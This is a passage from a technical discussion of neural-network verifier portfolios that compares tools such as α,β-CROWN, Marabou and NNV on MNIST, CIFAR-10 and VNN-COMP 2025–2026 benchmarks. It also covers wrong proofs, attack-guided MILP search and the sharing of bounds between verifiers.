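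| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| Any of the five | CPU | 1,913 | | 972 | |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| Any of the three | GPU | 2,308 | | 2,364 | |

No verifier dominates on both datasets. α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST problems, but BaDNB and MN-BaB together solved all of those problems too, so a portfolio of all three would solve just as many without α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved 250 problems that neither of the other two solved. Among the CPU verifiers on MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum have the highest Shapley values (618 and 600) but the lowest marginal contributions, because they mostly solve the same problems.

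König concludes that the leading verifiers complement each other more than any one dominates. The table supports this, but most of the gains from combining them are small. On MNIST, all five CPU verifiers together solved 114 more problems than VeriNet alone, a 6% improvement for up to five times the computing time.

### What a portfolio gained in the same time

In a fairer test, König paired the two best CPU verifiers for each dataset and limited each to half an hour, so the portfolio had one hour in total, the same as a single verifier.

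| Dataset | Best single verifier, one hour | Pair, half an hour each | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VeriNet, 1,799 | VeriNet and nnenum, 1,817 | 18 (1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurify, 915 | Neurify and VeriNet, 963 | 48 (5%) |

Verifiers complement each other partly for reasons that have little to do with their verification methods. Neurify failed on 1,000 of the MNIST problems because it couldn't read images in the format those networks use. On CIFAR-10, most failures of the CPU verifiers came from unsupported network structures or undefined errors, not from a lack of time or memory. A portfolio gets around such failures because another member may be able to load the network, while better neuron bounds would not help a verifier that can't.

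The CIFAR-10 results also provide little evidence about proofs. Of the 972 problems that the CPU verifiers solved there, 946 had counterexamples, so most of the pair's gain probably came from finding more counterexamples. On MNIST, by contrast, 1,744 of the 1,913 answers were proofs.

A wider test on MNIST, with nine values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04, gives the clearest sign that the verifiers' proofs complement each other. Marabou solved 784 problems that no other CPU verifier did, although VeriNet solved far more in total (15,800 against 9,457). König then added the GPU verifiers and cut their time limit by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds, because GPUs are more expensive to rent. Marabou still had the largest marginal contribution, with 44% of the sum over all eight verifiers, and 61% when only proofs counted. These shares depend on the rental prices and would fall if the GPU verifiers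 had more time.

The thesis also re-analyses the 2022 verification contest. On fully connected networks, the CPU verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN solved 411 and 397 problems, and each solved many that the other missed. Other CPU verifiers also solved all but three of these (one solved by nnenum and two by PeregriNN), and GPU verifiers solved those three. Two verifiers can therefore complement each other well and still add nothing to a larger portfolio.

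The results were different on convolutional and residual networks, where Marabou solved only 122 problems, compared with 312 for α,β-CROWN. But Marabou solved 36 problems that no other verifier solved, on CPU or GPU, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

Since then, α,β-CROWN has come to solve so many of the problems that other verifiers can add much less. The contest reports list how many problems each tool solved but not how many the tools solved in common. Even so, the totals limit what a portfolio could gain. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, so all the other tools together could have added at most 124, or 5%. In July 2026, it solved 3,164 of 3,373, which left at most 209, or 6%.

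In the Leiden tests, α,β-CROWN left 27% of the CIFAR-10 problems unsolved. This differs from its contest results partly because contest teams can tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance, while König used default settings and counted every error as a failure. A portfolio may therefore be more useful for an unfamiliar network than one would expect from the contest results.

The 2025 totals also show that some problems were solved by only one tool. On a benchmark of networks rewritten to contain more unstable neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 151 properties and all the other tools combined proved at most 89, so at least 62 properties were proved by α,β-CROWN alone. It was also the only tool to solve any problem on two other benchmarks, with 80 answers about neural controllers and 43 about traffic-sign classifiers. All three benchmarks belonged to the secondary track, which not every team entered.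 Other tools may also have solved problems that no other tool did, but this can't be established from the totals.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. Some also share code. The table lists seven of the 13 tools from 2026, with results from Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Source of bounds |
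|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | auto_LiRPA |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | Several methods, including bound propagation and zonotopes |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | Zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | auto_LiRPA |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | Its own bound propagation |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | Mainly star sets, a relative of zonotopes |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | auto_LiRPA |

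At least three of the 13 tools use the auto_LiRPA library, and Bright implements the same techniques in separate code. If the library's bounds are too loose for some network, the tools that use it all start from those loose bounds. They can still get different results because they search differently. On the 2025 benchmark of networks for computer systems, α,β-CROWN solved 194 problems and NeuralSAT solved 120.

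Vibecheck solved almost as many problems as α,β-CROWN, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. If new verifiers become this quick to write, a portfolio could include more that were written independently. That would reduce the risk of shared programming errors, but not the risk that the verifiers use the same loose relaxations, since vibecheck also optimises slopes in the style of α-CROWN.

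### When the first answer is wrong

A portfolio that accepts the first answer is only as trustworthy as its least reliable verifier. It can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it cannot check a proof this way.

The 2025 contest included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, designed to expose unsound verifiers. α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample for all 50, but NeuralSAT reported that it had proved 12 of the properties, and CORA 18. The judges scored the contest twice, once with no tolerance for rounding when checking counterexamples and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT had 12 more wrong answers and CORA had 18 more, matching the number of times each had contradicted α,β-CROWN on these problems.

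Similar conflicts can make a tool look more complementary than it is. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has 200 problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 100. But α,β-CROWN also reported 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs conflict with them. The judges counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong when they allowed the tolerance. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain its high total. On another benchmark, PyRAT answered all 100 problems and α,β-CROWN answered 99. But PyRAT reported 97 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported five counterexamples, so they conflict on at least two problems.

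The tolerance can create false conflicts, because an input that only nearly violates a property doesn't disprove it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore let a counterexample overrule another tool's proof only if, when the judges ran the network, it met the original conditions without any tolerance. A portfolio could adopt the same rule, but its other members would have to keep running after the first proof, which would lose some of the time the portfolio saves. It could also wait for two tools to prove the property, but proofs from two tools that share a bounding library are weaker evidence than proofs from two tools with unrelated code.

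### Attacks that narrow the search

A portfolio can also include an attack, which can't prove anything but often finds a counterexample quickly. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 contest, runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN.

An attack's result can also make a later integer program easier to solve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, use it this way in a tool called Agrify, which looks for the misclassified image closest to the original:

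1. An attack finds some misclassified image, at a distance ε̂ from the original.
2. A symbolic form of interval arithmetic, which keeps track of how neurons depend on the inputs, computes neuron bounds for all images within ε̂.
3. A MILP solver uses these bounds to find the closest misclassified image.

Suppose a neuron computes x₁ + x₂ + 0.15 and both inputs are 0 in the original image. If each input may change by up to 1, the neuron's value lies in [−1.85, 2.15], so it needs a binary variable. If the attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.05, the solver only has to consider changes up to 0.05. The value then lies in [0.05, 0.25], so the neuron is always active.

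Searching only the smaller region is still complete. The attack has found a real misclassified image at distance ε̂, so the closest one is no farther away and must lie inside the region, where the neuron bounds are sound. A weaker attack, which finds a more distant misclassified image, makes the region larger and the search slower but doesn't change the solver's answer.

This argument applies to finding the closest counterexample. The attack's estimate doesn't help prove that the network is robust at a fixed ε. If ε̂ ≤ ε, the attack has already shown that the network isn't robust. If ε̂ > ε, the bounds for ε̂ are sound but looser than those computed directly for ε.

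The experiments used the first 100 test images and allowed each pixel to change by at most 15/255. The table gives the total time in seconds for four MNIST networks. Venus is another complete verifier based on MILP.

| Network | ReLUs | Images with a counterexample | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNN1 | 48 | 96 of 99 | 203 | 1,452 | 50 |
| FNN2 | 60 | 87 of 99 | 566 | 2,262 | 67 |
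| FNN3 | 1,024 | 83 of 99 | 24,731 | 69,054 | 5,032 |
| FNN4 | 500 | 4 of 98 | 1,028 | 36,495 | 36,377 |

Zhu and colleagues report speedups of up to 69 times for Agrify, but the largest ratio between two completed runs in their tables is about 36, against MIPVerify on FNN4. On the other three networks, Agrify was 3 to 7 times as fast as MIPVerify, and Venus was faster than both. Venus had an easier task, though, because it can stop at any counterexample, while Agrify and MIPVerify look for the closest one.

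Most of the speedup on FNN4 probably comes from the faster way of computing bounds or from considering fewer labels. The attack can't explain it, because the network is robust on 94 of the 98 images. Any misclassified image the attack found for those 94 must lie beyond the limit, so its distance could not have shrunk the region.

By default, Agrify checks only whether the image's label can change to the one with the second-highest score. This can't prove robustness against all labels, because even if the solver finds no such change, the image might still change to another wrong label. In these tests, Agrify and MIPVerify reported the same number of robust images on every network. A full guarantee requires checking every wrong label, which takes more time.

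### What a portfolio cannot do

A portfolio can't solve a problem on which every member fails, but verifiers that exchange bounds sometimes can. In the small network, interval arithmetic puts r in [0, 4] and zonotopes put it in [−1, 3]. Suppose that the next layer computes

s = ReLU(r − 3.5) + ReLU(−r − 0.5),

and that we want to prove s ≤ 0.2. Interval arithmetic shows that the second ReLU is inactive, but it allows the first to reach 0.5. Zonotopes show that the first is inactive, but they allow the second to reach 0.5. Each method alone gives s ≤ 0.5, so a portfolio of the two returns "unknown", however long it runs. If they intersect their bounds on r first, they get [0, 3]. Both ReLUs are then inactive, and s is 0.

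Complete verifiers would each eventually solve the problem alone, so combining them changes only how long it takes. A combination that passes bounds may still owe part of its success to the portfolio effect. If the first verifier solves the easy problems and the second solves some of the rest, the total number solved rises even if the bounds are useless.

An experiment could separate the two effects by using the same tools, problems and total time in every run:

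| Run | First part of the time | Rest of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First verifier alone | First verifier | First verifier |
| Second verifier alone | Second verifier | Second verifier |
| Portfolio | First verifier | Second verifier, starting from scratch |
| Bounds passed | First verifier | Second verifier, starting from the first one's bounds |

The difference between the portfolio and the better single verifier is the gain from the verifiers' complementary strengths, and the difference between the last two runs is the gain from passing bounds. If one verifier uses a GPU and the other a CPU, the time limits could be adjusted for rental prices, as in the Leiden study.

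The test problems should include some that neither verifier can solve alone. Ladner and colleagues describe a suitable set of 60 robustness problems, sorted by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, including 18 that it failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Choosing problems on which α,β-CROWN fails would exaggerate any gain over α,β-CROWN alone, but the comparison between the last two runs would still be fair.

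Hybrid MILP already follows the portfolio schedule, because it passes the images that α,β-CROWN leaves undecided to partial MILP, but not the neuron bounds. Running it again with those bounds and the same total time would complete the comparison.

The RefineZono experiments allow a rough estimate of how much time the better bounds saved. Replacing interval bounds with zonotope bounds cut the average time per image from 123 to 28 seconds, a saving of 95. Part of this came from the images that zonotopes settled alone, fewer than 40%, which the solver could skip. If these images would have taken the solver as long as the average image, skipping them saved less than 49 seconds, and the better bounds saved at least 46, about half of the total. The skipped images were probably easier than average, in which case the better bounds saved more. Running zonotopes first, and then the integer program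 with only interval bounds on the images they left open, would test this estimate.
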